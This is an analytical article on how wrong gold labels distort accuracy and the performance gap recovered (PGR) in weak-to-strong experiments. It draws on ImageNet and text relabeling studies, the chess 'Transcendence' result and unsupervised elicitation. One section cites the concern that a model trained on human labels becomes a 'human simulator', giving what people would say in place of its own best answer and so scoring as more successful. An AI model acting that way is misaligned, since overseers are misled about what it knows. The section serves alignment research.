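A = a + e(q − r)

A model's measured accuracy is now too high if, on mislabeled items, it repeats the wrong label more often than it gives the true one, even if it does both rarely. For example, this happens if it repeats the wrong label on 30% of these items and gives the true label on 20%. In the formula for PGR, *q* − *r* replaces 2*q*, and the numerator and denominator still each shift by at most 2*e*.

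Random errors still cancel if wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes. With 1,000 classes, a wrong model answer will almost never match a wrong gold label by chance, so measured accuracy is close to (1 − *e*)*a*. Every difference in accuracy is therefore multiplied by about 1 − *e*, instead of the two-class factor of 1 − 2*e*.

In the AlexNet experiment, the gap for the ResNet-50 student was 7.1 points. If 8.3% of the gold labels are wrong, which is the lower of Volkov and colleagues' two counts, the worst-case shift is 16.6 points, more than twice the gap. If *q* − *r* were only 0.2 higher for the ceiling than for AlexNet and the student, label errors would account for about 1.7 points of the gap, and true PGR would be about 0.75 instead of 0.58. This is only an illustration, since it ignores images with several valid labels or none.

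### Errors in one class, and ROC AUC

Errors that are random within each class may still distort a PGR based on accuracy if they are more common in one class than in the other. Suppose that half of the items are truly "yes" and that annotators mislabel 10% of those but none of the "no" items. The models have these accuracies:

| Model | On true "yes" items | On true "no" items | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
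|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 80% | 70% | 69% |
| Student | 90% | 70% | 80% | 76% |
| Ceiling | 90% | 90% | 90% | 86% |

The true performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.50 and the measured PGR is 0.41. None of the models has learned the annotators' errors, but all the wrong labels are "no" and the supervisor answers "no" too often. It therefore matches 40% of the wrong labels by coincidence, while the other two models match 10%.

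Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that two other measures avoid this problem. One is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on items labeled "yes" and its accuracy on items labeled "no". In the example above, it gives a PGR of 0.50 from the faulty labels. The other is ROC AUC, which scores a model's ranking of the items. If α is the share of gold "yes" labels that should be "no", and β is the share of gold "no" labels that should be "yes", then:

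measured AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2

This relationship is again linear and the same for every model, so PGR does not change. EleutherAI computed PGR from AUC, so its results are less sensitive to these errors than results based on plain accuracy. Menon and colleagues also proved that, among weighted sums of the two classes' error rates, only balanced error and its scaled versions always have this linear relationship. Plain accuracy has it in special cases, such as when errors are equally common in both classes.

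AUC gives no such protection when models have learned the errors. If a model gives every item one of two scores, high for "yes" and low for "no", its AUC equals its balanced accuracy. If the models in the earlier example worked this way and their errors were spread evenly over two classes of equal size, the student with a true PGR of 1.03 would still have a measured PGR of 0.80.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) examines errors whose probability depends on the individual item. Given enough data, choosing the model with the highest AUC on the faulty labels still leads to the best ranking, but only under added conditions, including one that links the chance of an error to how likely the item is to be a true "yes". This guarantee is about finding the best model, and it does not imply that the PGR will be correct for a student whose performance is between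 the supervisor's and the ceiling.

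## Whether models repeat the annotators' errors

The best evidence comes from ImageNet, where models trained on the dataset's own labels repeat a little over half of its label errors, while models that learned from other data mostly repeat 30% to 50%. This gap looks larger in text datasets, but those estimates are less reliable. Most auditors look for errors among gold labels that differ from some model's prediction, so they tend to miss the errors that models repeat.

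### How confident learning finds label errors

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched the test sets of ten widely used datasets for label errors. They used an algorithm called confident learning to choose which items people should check.

A model estimates the probability of each class for every test item, without having trained on that item's label. The algorithm sets a separate threshold for each class. For "fox", the threshold is the average probability of "fox" across the items labeled "fox". An item labeled "dog" counts as a probable fox if its probability of "fox" reaches that threshold. If an item reaches the thresholds for several classes, the algorithm counts it under the most probable of them. Separate thresholds keep the algorithm from ignoring classes to which the model always gives low probabilities.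 The algorithm uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many items, starting with those where the probability of another class exceeds that of the gold label by the most.

Five crowd workers checked each flagged item and confirmed an average of 51% of the suspected errors:

| Dataset | Items | Estimated share of label errors |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
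| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

The average is 3.3%, which Northcutt and colleagues treat as a minimum. To see what the algorithm had missed, the three researchers and an experienced data labeler reviewed 934 flagged and 1,000 unflagged ImageNet images. They did not know which images were flagged, and spent an average of 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Unflagged images make up 89% of the dataset, so their problems add about 14 percentage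 points to the original 6% estimate, raising it to about 20%.

Much of that 20% is ambiguity, since both the gold label and the algorithm's alternative applied in more than half of the problem cases among the unflagged images. Without these cases, the same review implies that about 9% of ImageNet's gold labels are wrong, which agrees well with the later relabeling efforts.

### Why NASNet fell and ResNet-18 rose

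For 1,428 ImageNet images, most of the workers chose the label the algorithm had proposed. Northcutt and colleagues rescored 34 models on these images. NASNet-large, a large network, matched the original labels more often than any other model but ranked 29th on the corrected labels. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first.

| Model | Matches the wrong gold label | Matches the corrected label | Rank, original → corrected |
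|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 → 1 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 → 2 |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 → 28 |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 → 29 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 → 34 |

The first column of percentages is the repeat rate. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the annotators' systematic errors more closely, and that researchers may have favored newer designs partly because those designs matched ImageNet's faulty validation labels. They did not test which explanation is right.

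Rankings on the whole validation set barely changed, because corrected images make up only 2.9% of the images left after dropping uncertain ones. These errors favor NASNet-large over ResNet-18 by only about 0.8 points, based on putting the table's figures into the formula for measured accuracy. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of corrected images rose to about 9%.

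The reversal is weaker evidence against large models than it appears. The algorithm flagged possible label errors using a ResNet-50's probabilities, so errors that the ResNet-50 repeated were unlikely to enter the sample. The repeat rates in the table are therefore too low, especially for models similar to the ResNet-50. The corrected label was also always the alternative that the algorithm chose from those probabilities, which gave an advantage to models with similar predictions.

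Size also explains the rankings poorly. Two versions of ResNet-50, with the same architecture but from different software libraries, ranked 2nd and 28th. Two versions of VGG-16 ranked 10th and 30th. The bottom three were AlexNet and two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network. ResNet-18 finished first, 8.7 points ahead of second place, which is a bigger gap than the one between second place and NASNet-large. Its lead may be due more to how the images were chosen than to its size.

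### Repeat rates on relabeled ImageNet images

Estimates are more trustworthy when people relabel every image, not only those where a model's prediction differs from the gold label. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) did this for 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. They left out most of the wildlife classes that only specialists can tell apart. For 2,972 images (9.5%), the gold label was wrong and at least one other ImageNet class was right.

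They rescored 13 models, and their figures are detailed enough to calculate repeat rates. EVA-02, for example, matched the gold label on 90.13% of all images and was correct under both sets of labels on 84.37%. The difference, 5.76% of 31,250, is 1,800 images on which it matched a wrong gold label. That is 61% of the 2,972. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Uses ImageNet's training labels | Repeats the wrong gold label | Gives a correct label |
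|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Yes | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Yes | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| DINOv3, nearest neighbors | Yes | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| SigLIP 2, giant version | No | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3, text-guided | No | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-VL | No | 0.30 | 0.39 |

"No" means that the model was not trained specifically as an ImageNet classifier. The labels may still have been somewhere in its training data.

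EfficientNet-L2 still repeats more than half of the errors, despite training meant to make it robust to label noise. The two DINOv3 rows are the most relevant to weak-to-strong experiments, because the students and ceilings in the AlexNet experiment were simple classifiers on top of an earlier DINO model. The nearest-neighbor version finds the 11 training images most similar to a new one and uses their labels. The text-guided version matches images to class names and needs no ImageNet labels. Its repeat rate is 0.10 lower than the nearest-neighbor version's, which suggests that a model picks up some of the annotators' errors from their labels. The comparison is imperfect because the nearest-neighbor version uses a much larger network.

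SigLIP 2 repeats nearly half of the errors even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels. Many wrong labels are plausible at first sight, so a model can make the same mistake as an annotator without having learned it from one. Some of the corrections are also wrong. Kisel and colleagues had annotators recheck images whose gold label was supposedly wrong, focusing on those where GPT-4o disagreed with the new label. In about half of these cases, the annotators replaced the new label with GPT-4o's answer or added that answer to it. If the original gold label was right, the calculation counts a model's right answer as a repeated error, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat too high.

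The new labels cut EVA-02's lead over GPT-4o from 13.7 points to 7.7. By the formula for measured accuracy, wrong gold labels account for about 3.1 points of that 6-point drop. The rest comes from images with several valid labels or none. Kisel and colleagues counted every answer as correct on images with no valid label, which most helped the models that had matched the gold labels least often on those images.

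Volkov and colleagues relabeled the whole validation set and found a similar pattern with newer models. On images with one valid class and a wrong gold label, GPT-5.4 gave the valid class 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. When such images had a correct gold label, EVA-02 gave the valid class 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 81%.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 103 classifiers on ImageNet and compared their answers with Volkov and colleagues' labels. The median classifier repeated 47% of the wrong gold labels. On CIFAR-10, the median repeat rate was 53%. These rates include images with no valid class, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table.

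All 66 classifiers in the main group trained on ImageNet disagreed with the gold label on 1,892 images. Among those whose labels could be judged, 61% had a wrong gold label, compared with 11% of the whole validation set. Unanimous disagreement is therefore a good sign of a label error, but it finds only about 1,100 of the roughly 5,400 wrong labels. For each of the other wrong labels, about four fifths of the total, at least one of the 66 classifiers repeated the error.

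Guo also rescored models on ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark made of images that an earlier model could not classify. The benchmark's key had no correct answer for 32% of the images taken from ImageNet. When Guo accepted only classes that the annotators had found in each image, the best model's accuracy barely changed, rising from 64.3% to 65.3%. However, about 26% of its former errors became correct and 13% of its former successes became wrong. The answers that became wrong had added about 8 points to its accuracy. In all of them, the model had named a class that was not in the image, so a stable overall score can hide many repeated errors.

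### GPT-4 and DeBERTa on corrected text labels

The most useful rescoring for text comes from Nahum and colleagues, who sampled 160 items from each of four datasets that label whether one text is factually consistent with another. They ran two language models, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, on every item with four different prompts and averaged the probabilities. Two of the researchers then reviewed every item on which this ensemble's answer differed from the gold label. They saw the items in random order, without the gold label or the ensemble's answer. They agreed with each other on 76% of the items at first and 93% after discussion.

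| Dataset | Task | Labels the ensemble disputed | Labels found wrong | Lower bound for the full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

The ensemble was right in slightly fewer than half of the disputes, but in more than two thirds of those where its confidence exceeded 95%. Disagreement is therefore a reason to check a gold label, but not enough reason to change it.

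Nahum and colleagues then rescored nine models. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.73 on the original labels to 0.83 on the corrected ones. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model that they had fine-tuned on the original labels, fell from 0.76 to 0.73. These scores pool all 640 items, of which 84 (13.1%) had a wrong label, so the formula for measured accuracy can be solved for the repeat rate:

| Model | Fine-tuned on these datasets | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels | Calculated repeat rate |
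|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with earlier training on similar tasks | Yes | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Yes | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

Rounding in the published accuracies could shift each repeat rate by about 0.04 either way.

The large difference between GPT-4 and DeBERTa-v3 is partly an artifact of the audit. The researchers reviewed only items on which the ensemble disagreed with the gold label, so they could not find any error that the ensemble repeated. GPT-4 was half of that ensemble, so its repeat rate was bound to be low. If 5% of the undisputed labels were also wrong, and GPT-4 repeated all of these roughly 23 additional errors, its repeat rate would rise from 0.12 to about 0.31. That would still be well below DeBERTa-v3's 0.61, although hidden errors could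 change DeBERTa-v3's rate too.

Nahum and colleagues think that DeBERTa-v3 learned a misleading class balance, because the original labels call too many texts inconsistent. On the mislabeled items, 58% of the texts were consistent, but the model called only 36% of them consistent. A model that called a random 36% of these items consistent would match the wrong labels 52% of the time, so the class balance could account for most of DeBERTa-v3's 0.61. With only 84 errors, the remaining difference is too small to show that the model had learned which items annotators get wrong.

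Their training experiment gives some further evidence that models learn from wrong labels. When the researchers flipped the training labels that the ensemble disagreed with most confidently, the fine-tuned models' ROC AUC improved by up to 4%. Flipping the same number of labels at random did not help. But the ensemble also influenced which test labels the researchers corrected, so part of the improvement could come from training the models to match the ensemble.

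The fine-tuned models are the closest match to the ceiling model in a weak-to-strong experiment, since both learn directly from the gold labels. PAWS is also one of Burns and colleagues' 22 datasets, but the pooled scores don't show how often any model repeated the errors in PAWS alone.

### Revised benchmarks

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from fifteen benchmarks on which leading models already scored well, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. They had several language models answer each question and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise faulty. None of the fifteen is among Burns and colleagues' 22 benchmarks.

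In the fourteen text benchmarks, 310 questions were removed and only 26 had their answers corrected. As in HellaSwag, faulty or ambiguous questions seem to be much more common than wrong gold answers. These faults explained 77% of the models' apparent errors on SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems, and 48% on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. They explained only 10% on Winograd WSC, which tests what pronouns refer to. Many disagreements with the gold label were therefore the models' mistakes, even on easy tasks.

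Like Beyer and colleagues' relabeling of ImageNet, this method misses errors that every model repeats, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge.

MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, allows a check that depends less on models. Fourteen human experts reviewed part of it and flagged faulty questions. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) compares the difficulty of flagged and unflagged questions for language models, on a scale where a higher number means fewer models match the official answer. The flagged questions average 1.86 and the others −0.10. This suggests that repeat rates are fairly low among general-purpose language models, because the flagged questions would not look so much harder if most models repeated the wrong official answers. The comparison does not give a figure for the repeat rate, and some flagged questions may be hard because they are unclear.

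Experts also make mistakes when they revise a benchmark. Vendrow and colleagues compared their own revision with the experts' on 100 MMLU mathematics questions. The two revisions disagreed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Memorized gold labels

A model may also repeat an error because it saw the gold labels during pretraining. Burns and colleagues' text datasets are public, so a large model's pretraining data could include these labels even if the experimenters withhold them during fine-tuning. A student could then match a wrong gold label that its weak supervisor did not produce.

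Rewording a question can reveal whether a model has memorized it. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases. A model that has the necessary skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorized the question should do better on the original. Memorization raised scores but seldom changed which model ranked higher. This is only partly reassuring for PGR, which depends on the size of the differences between models as well as on their order.

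Corrected labels allow a more direct test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) studies the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models ranked 4,917 items by how strongly their answers conflicted with the gold label. People reviewed the 363 most suspicious items and corrected 211. A model that had memorized the old labels should keep giving the old answers to those 211 items, so its accuracy on them should fall after the correction. The paper presents this test as evidence about memorization, not proof.

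The way the items were chosen weakens the test, because the panel would rarely have flagged a wrong label that most of its models had memorized. The test would be more informative on items that people had picked at random or reviewed in full.

Nahum and colleagues point out that memorization would also make their language models worse at finding errors, since the models would tend to repeat the old labels. This makes the errors the models did find more convincing, but the errors they missed could include memorized ones.

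### Weak-to-strong students

Nobody appears to have rescored a weak-to-strong experiment on corrected labels, so there is no direct estimate of how often students repeat human errors. Evidence from EVA-02 and DeBERTa-v3 suggests that a ceiling model could repeat half or more of these errors. AlexNet, which also trained on ImageNet's labels, had a repeat rate of 11%, but that figure comes from Northcutt and colleagues' selected sample and is almost certainly too low.

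It is harder to predict how often the student will repeat the annotators' errors, because it trains on the supervisor's predictions instead of the gold labels. The rate may also depend on how long the student trains, since students tend to improve at first and only later copy a real supervisor's errors. When Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random instead, students often kept improving throughout training. The researchers measured improvement against the original gold labels, so the experiment does not show how many of the copied errors began with a human annotator.

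ImageNet would be the easiest dataset for checking whether models repeat the annotators' errors. Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels cover all 50,000 images that Burns and colleagues used to train and test their DINO students, so anyone with the models' predictions could calculate how often AlexNet, the students and the ceiling models do.

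## Whether a student better than its labels is scored as wrong

A student that gives the true answer on a mislabeled item is always scored as wrong on that item. Its overall score still usually rises as it improves, because most gold labels are correct. The score falls only if more than half of the student's newly correct answers are on mislabeled items, which is most likely when it already gets almost every correctly labeled item right.

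### What happens on a single item

The scorer checks only whether the student's answer matches the gold label:

| Gold label | Student's answer | Earns the point? | Is the student right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The true answer | Yes | Yes |
| Right | A wrong answer | No | No |
| Wrong | The true answer | No | Yes |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | Yes | No |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer (three or more classes) | No | No |
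| One of several defensible labels | Another defensible label | No | Nobody can say it is wrong |

Suppose two students give the same answers on all but 10 of 1,000 yes/no test items, and those 10 all have wrong gold labels. The first student answers all 10 correctly, and the second repeats the annotators' errors. The first student is truly 1 point more accurate, but it scores 1 point lower. If the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling is 10 points, the first student's PGR is 0.1 lower.

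The better a model gets, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really true answers. With yes/no labels, this share is:

*e*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *A*)

Here *e* is the fraction of gold labels that are wrong, *q* is the model's repeat rate and *A* is its measured accuracy. In the earlier worked example, mislabeled items accounted for about 10% of the supervisor's lost points and 30% of the student's. They account for all of a perfect student's lost points, because it gets every correctly labeled item right.

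### When improvement lowers the score

Suppose a student learns to answer an additional share *g* of the correctly labeled items and an additional share *h* of the mislabeled ones. With yes/no labels:

change in true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*g* + *eh*

change in measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*g* − *eh*

The measured score therefore falls only if *h* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times as large as *g*, which means that more than half of the newly right answers are on mislabeled items. If 5% of the labels are wrong, *h* has to be more than 19 times *g*. If 16% are wrong, as may be true of preference labels, *h* has to be more than about 5 times *g*.

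Becoming more accurate rarely lowers a student's score unless the student is already near the top of the scale, with little left to gain on correctly labeled items. Suppose a student is right on 99% of the correctly labeled items and repeats the wrong label on half of the 5% of items that are mislabeled. Getting the remaining correctly labeled items right would raise its score by just under 1 point, but getting all the mislabeled items right would lower it by 2.5 points.

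In the extreme case, a perfect student scores 1 − *e* and a model that copies every gold label scores 100%, though it can copy the random errors only if it has seen the test labels. If 3% of the labels contain systematic errors and 2% contain random ones, the possibilities are:

| Model | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true answer | 100% | 95% |
| Repeats the systematic errors, otherwise always right | 97% | 98% |
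| Has memorized every gold label | 95% | 100% |

The measured order is the reverse of the true order.

### Copying the supervisor and copying people

Burns and colleagues cite a concern from theoretical work by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2022) that a model trained on human labels may become a "human simulator". Such a model outputs what a person would say instead of its own best answer. The two answers differ only where people are wrong, and on those items the simulator scores higher against human gold labels.

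In a weak-to-strong experiment, a student that copies the supervisor exactly gets a PGR of 0, while one that matches all of the annotators' labels gets the highest PGR possible.

Burns and colleagues measured only how much students copied the supervisor. With ordinary training, students agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The added confidence term reduced copying further. In a few settings, students trained with it matched the gold labels more often than they matched the supervisor's labels they had trained on.

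These measurements also depend on the gold labels. If the supervisor gives the true answer on a mislabeled item and the student agrees, the student's answer counts as a copied mistake. In the worked example, this would apply to up to a tenth of the supervisor's apparent mistakes.

The results may make copying look like a smaller problem than it will be when people supervise stronger models. Burns and colleagues point out that their students had not learned to imitate small models during pretraining, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. To test an extreme case, they stated the supervisor's answer in every prompt. The students then mostly copied the supervisor, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term.

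No such experiment exists for copying the annotators. It would be harder to notice, because it would look like success.

### How a model can exceed the labels it learned from

A model trained on enough labels learns which answer is most common for each kind of item it can recognize. If the labels for one kind are right more than half the time, the model can be right every time. If they are usually wrong, it learns the wrong answer. Suppose that a yes/no dataset has three kinds of items:

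| Kind of item | Share of items | Share of labels that are right | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 90% | True answer |
| Hard | 30% | 60% | True answer |
| Misleading | 10% | 40% | Wrong answer |

The training labels are right 76% of the time, and the model trained on them is right 90% of the time. The random errors on the easy and hard items averaged out, but the model learned the systematic error on the misleading items. The model would score 78% against test labels from the same annotators, and a perfect model would score 76%.

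Psychologists observed such improvements long before neural networks were common. Xu and colleagues cite Goldberg (1970), who found that simple models trained to mimic experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts on new cases.

Chess is a cleaner test because winning games does not depend on anyone's labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models never received the rules. The researchers rated them by having each play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

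The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, but only at a low "temperature", which makes a model choose its most likely move almost every time. Choosing moves this way amounts to a majority vote among the players. When a model instead chose each move about as often as the players would, it also reproduced their blunders. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model that samples this way cannot outperform the best of the experts it learned from.

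The vote helped most in a few positions. Lowering the first model's temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 points in some.

The third model did not exceed a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker players' mistakes are varied enough to cancel out, while players rated 1500 tend to make the same ones. The moves in the third model's training data were indeed less varied, though the comparison covered only positions that occurred often. Zhang and colleagues also stress that their models removed errors and did not find ideas that human experts could not.

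A student in a weak-to-strong experiment also has knowledge from pretraining that its supervisor lacks. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after learning from a supervisor with 70%, and attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. Such knowledge could let the student correct even a systematic error, which averaging cannot do. If the student does correct one, its answer will differ from the gold label and be scored as wrong.

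### Models that outperform human labelers

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The bloggers had reported their own gender, so the gold labels did not depend on annotators' guesses. Five annotators were right on 60% of a test sample. A Llama model trained without any human labels was right on about 80%, almost the same as one trained on the gold labels.

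If the annotators' guesses had been the gold labels, this model's measured accuracy would have been only 56%, assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It would match them when both are right (0.8 × 0.6) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.4). A perfect model would have scored 60%, and one that always agreed with the annotators would have scored 100%.

The training method has a model label the data itself. It starts with a few random labels and searches for a set in which the model can easily predict each label from the others. It also rules out contradictions, such as two different answers to one mathematics problem both being labeled correct. The model then trains on these labels.

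On Alpaca, a set of chatbot responses, Wen and colleagues compared this method with training on real preference labels, each from one person. They tested both models against the majority vote of four people. The model trained on human labels matched the vote 65.5% of the time, and the model trained on its own labels matched it 68.0%. Voting removes many individual mistakes from the test labels, but not habits the labelers share, so a student that avoids individual mistakes scores higher when the test labels are votes.

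*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that methods like this are not truly unsupervised, because pretraining provides the missing supervision. A model can also pick up people's misconceptions from pretraining, but Wen and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common ones, are encouraging. A model trained on its own labels scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for one trained on gold labels. Wen and colleagues could not rule out that Llama had seen the test questions during pretraining.

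Another of their comparisons shows that random errors are not always harmless. They randomly flipped some correct labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the model's own labels. Models prompted with examples that had the randomly flipped labels did substantially worse than models prompted with examples that had the self-made ones. A prompt holds few examples (at most 160 for Alpaca), probably too few for random errors to average out.

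### What a PGR above 1 means

A PGR above 1 means the student scored higher than the ceiling. The formula allows this, although *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical analysis, notes that PGR usually lies between 0 and 1.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports several such results on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The supervisor answered each training question ten times, and the student trained only on questions where enough of the answers agreed. The student then answered the discarded questions. The researchers added its most consistent answers to the training data and trained the original large model again.

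| Models | Test set | Supervisor | Ceiling | Student | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | GSM8K, 1,319 questions | 74.8% | 80.4% | 81.5% | 1.21 |
| Llama 3 | MATH, 500 questions | 23.8% | 33.2% | 35.2% | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek | MATH, 500 questions | 11.4% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek | MATH, 5,000 questions | 9.3% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 1.07 |

Chance explains much of the excess. On the 500 MATH questions, the DeepSeek student beat the ceiling by 11 questions, or 2.2 points. If the two models' results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than the lead. The actual standard error is somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. On 5,000 questions, the lead shrank to 0.8 points.

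Shi and colleagues attribute the lower PGR on the larger set to the supervisor's lower score. The lower score accounts for at most about 0.05 of the 0.20 drop, and the rest comes from the student's smaller lead over the ceiling. Of the 13 combinations of settings they tried, seven had a PGR above 1 on the small test set, but only three did on the large one. The best of the three reached 1.11, so some students may really have been slightly better than the ceiling.

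Wrong gold labels could also explain a PGR above 1, but only some kinds of error have this effect. Random errors in the training labels can make the ceiling less accurate, which lowers its score. Systematic errors tend to raise its score, because the test labels usually contain the same errors. Neither effect is likely to be large in mathematics, because a wrong final answer is usually a particular number that a model can hardly learn to predict on a new question.

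A more likely explanation is that the student had better training material than the ceiling model. Its supervisor, an already extensively trained chat model, wrote out its reasoning step by step. The ceiling model was trained on the datasets' own solutions, which may have been less useful for training. When Shi and colleagues trained the student on answers without the reasoning, it did worse than its supervisor on both datasets.

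For tasks with yes/no labels, the formula for measured accuracy shows when a lead over the ceiling is real:

true lead = measured lead − 2*e*(*q_s* − *q_c*)

If the student repeats no more of the label errors than the ceiling does, its true lead is at least as large as its measured lead, apart from sampling noise. This is plausible when only the ceiling was trained on gold labels. If the student repeats more of the errors, its measured lead may not be real. For example, when 5% of the labels are wrong, a measured lead of 2 points disappears if the student repeats 20 percentage points more of the errors than the ceiling does.

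### Proving that a model beats its annotators

Xu and colleagues found a way to show, without any true labels, that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. They calculate the highest accuracy the annotators could have and the lowest the model could have, and the model is better if its minimum is above the annotators' maximum.

The annotators' maximum comes from how often they agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right with probability *p* and their successes are independent, they are both right with probability *p*². This gives:

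average accuracy of annotators ≤ √(average agreement)

If annotators agree 81% of the time, for example, their average accuracy is at most 90%. The bound still holds if annotators tend to be right on the same items or if they share mistakes, since shared mistakes only increase agreement. It can fail if one annotator tends to be right where another is wrong, as might happen with specialists in different fields.

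The strict version of the bound counts each annotator as agreeing with themselves, which makes it too generous when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues therefore also calculate an approximate version that leaves out these pairs.

The model's true accuracy is at least its measured accuracy against the annotators' combined labels. This holds only if the model does not repeat too many of the annotators' errors.

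They applied the method to two datasets, SST and SNLI. SST contains sentences from film reviews labeled for sentiment, with either two classes (SST-2, one of the 22 text datasets) or five (SST-5). SNLI contains pairs of sentences, labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

| Dataset | Annotators' maximum, strict | Annotators' maximum, approximate | Best model's measured accuracy | Confidence that the model is better |
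|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SNLI | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| SST-5 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | None |

The SNLI result is much more certain because its test set has 10,000 items, compared with 1,821 for SST-2. These confidence figures account only for sampling noise and assume that the method's other conditions hold.

The condition on the model is the doubtful one, because the best models were trained on labels from the same annotation projects as the gold labels. If 3% of SST-2's gold labels are wrong and the best model repeats 70% of those errors, its true accuracy is 95.9%, which is below its measured accuracy and just below the annotators' strict maximum. Xu and colleagues could not check this condition on either dataset.

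A ceiling model that repeats most of the annotators' errors violates the condition in the same way, as in the worked example. This probably happens in practice, since some of the rescored image and text classifiers repeated about 60% of the wrong gold labels.

A student that never trained on gold labels is more likely to meet the condition. One could therefore show that a student is more accurate than the average annotator even when its PGR is below 1. But the calculation requires several labels per item, so it may be impossible for many of the 22 text datasets. In BoolQ, for example, most items have only one label.

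### When human judgment defines the right answer

All of this assumes that a true label exists apart from what people think. The blog posts had one, because each author knew their own gender. It is less clear whether the examples in the four ETHICS datasets do. In one dataset, the model has to decide whether an excuse is valid, and in another, whether a statement about justice is reasonable.

If the task is to predict widely shared moral judgments, a gold label is wrong only if it misreports them, perhaps because the workers misread the scenario or were an unusual group. A student can be right when it disagrees with these workers, but not when nearly everyone disagrees with it, so the task calls for a human simulator.

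If the labels are meant as evidence about what is right, everyone could be mistaken. Many societies accepted slavery, and a model that matched their judgments perfectly would have been wrong about it. A student could therefore be better than all of its annotators, but collecting more labels from the same people would not show it. Whoever judged the disagreement would need an argument that the student's answer was right.

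Personal preferences are a simpler case. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model this rule. Without labels, the model did no better than guessing. Its own idea of a good poem may have been sensible, but the task was to match someone else's taste, which only that person's labels could reveal.

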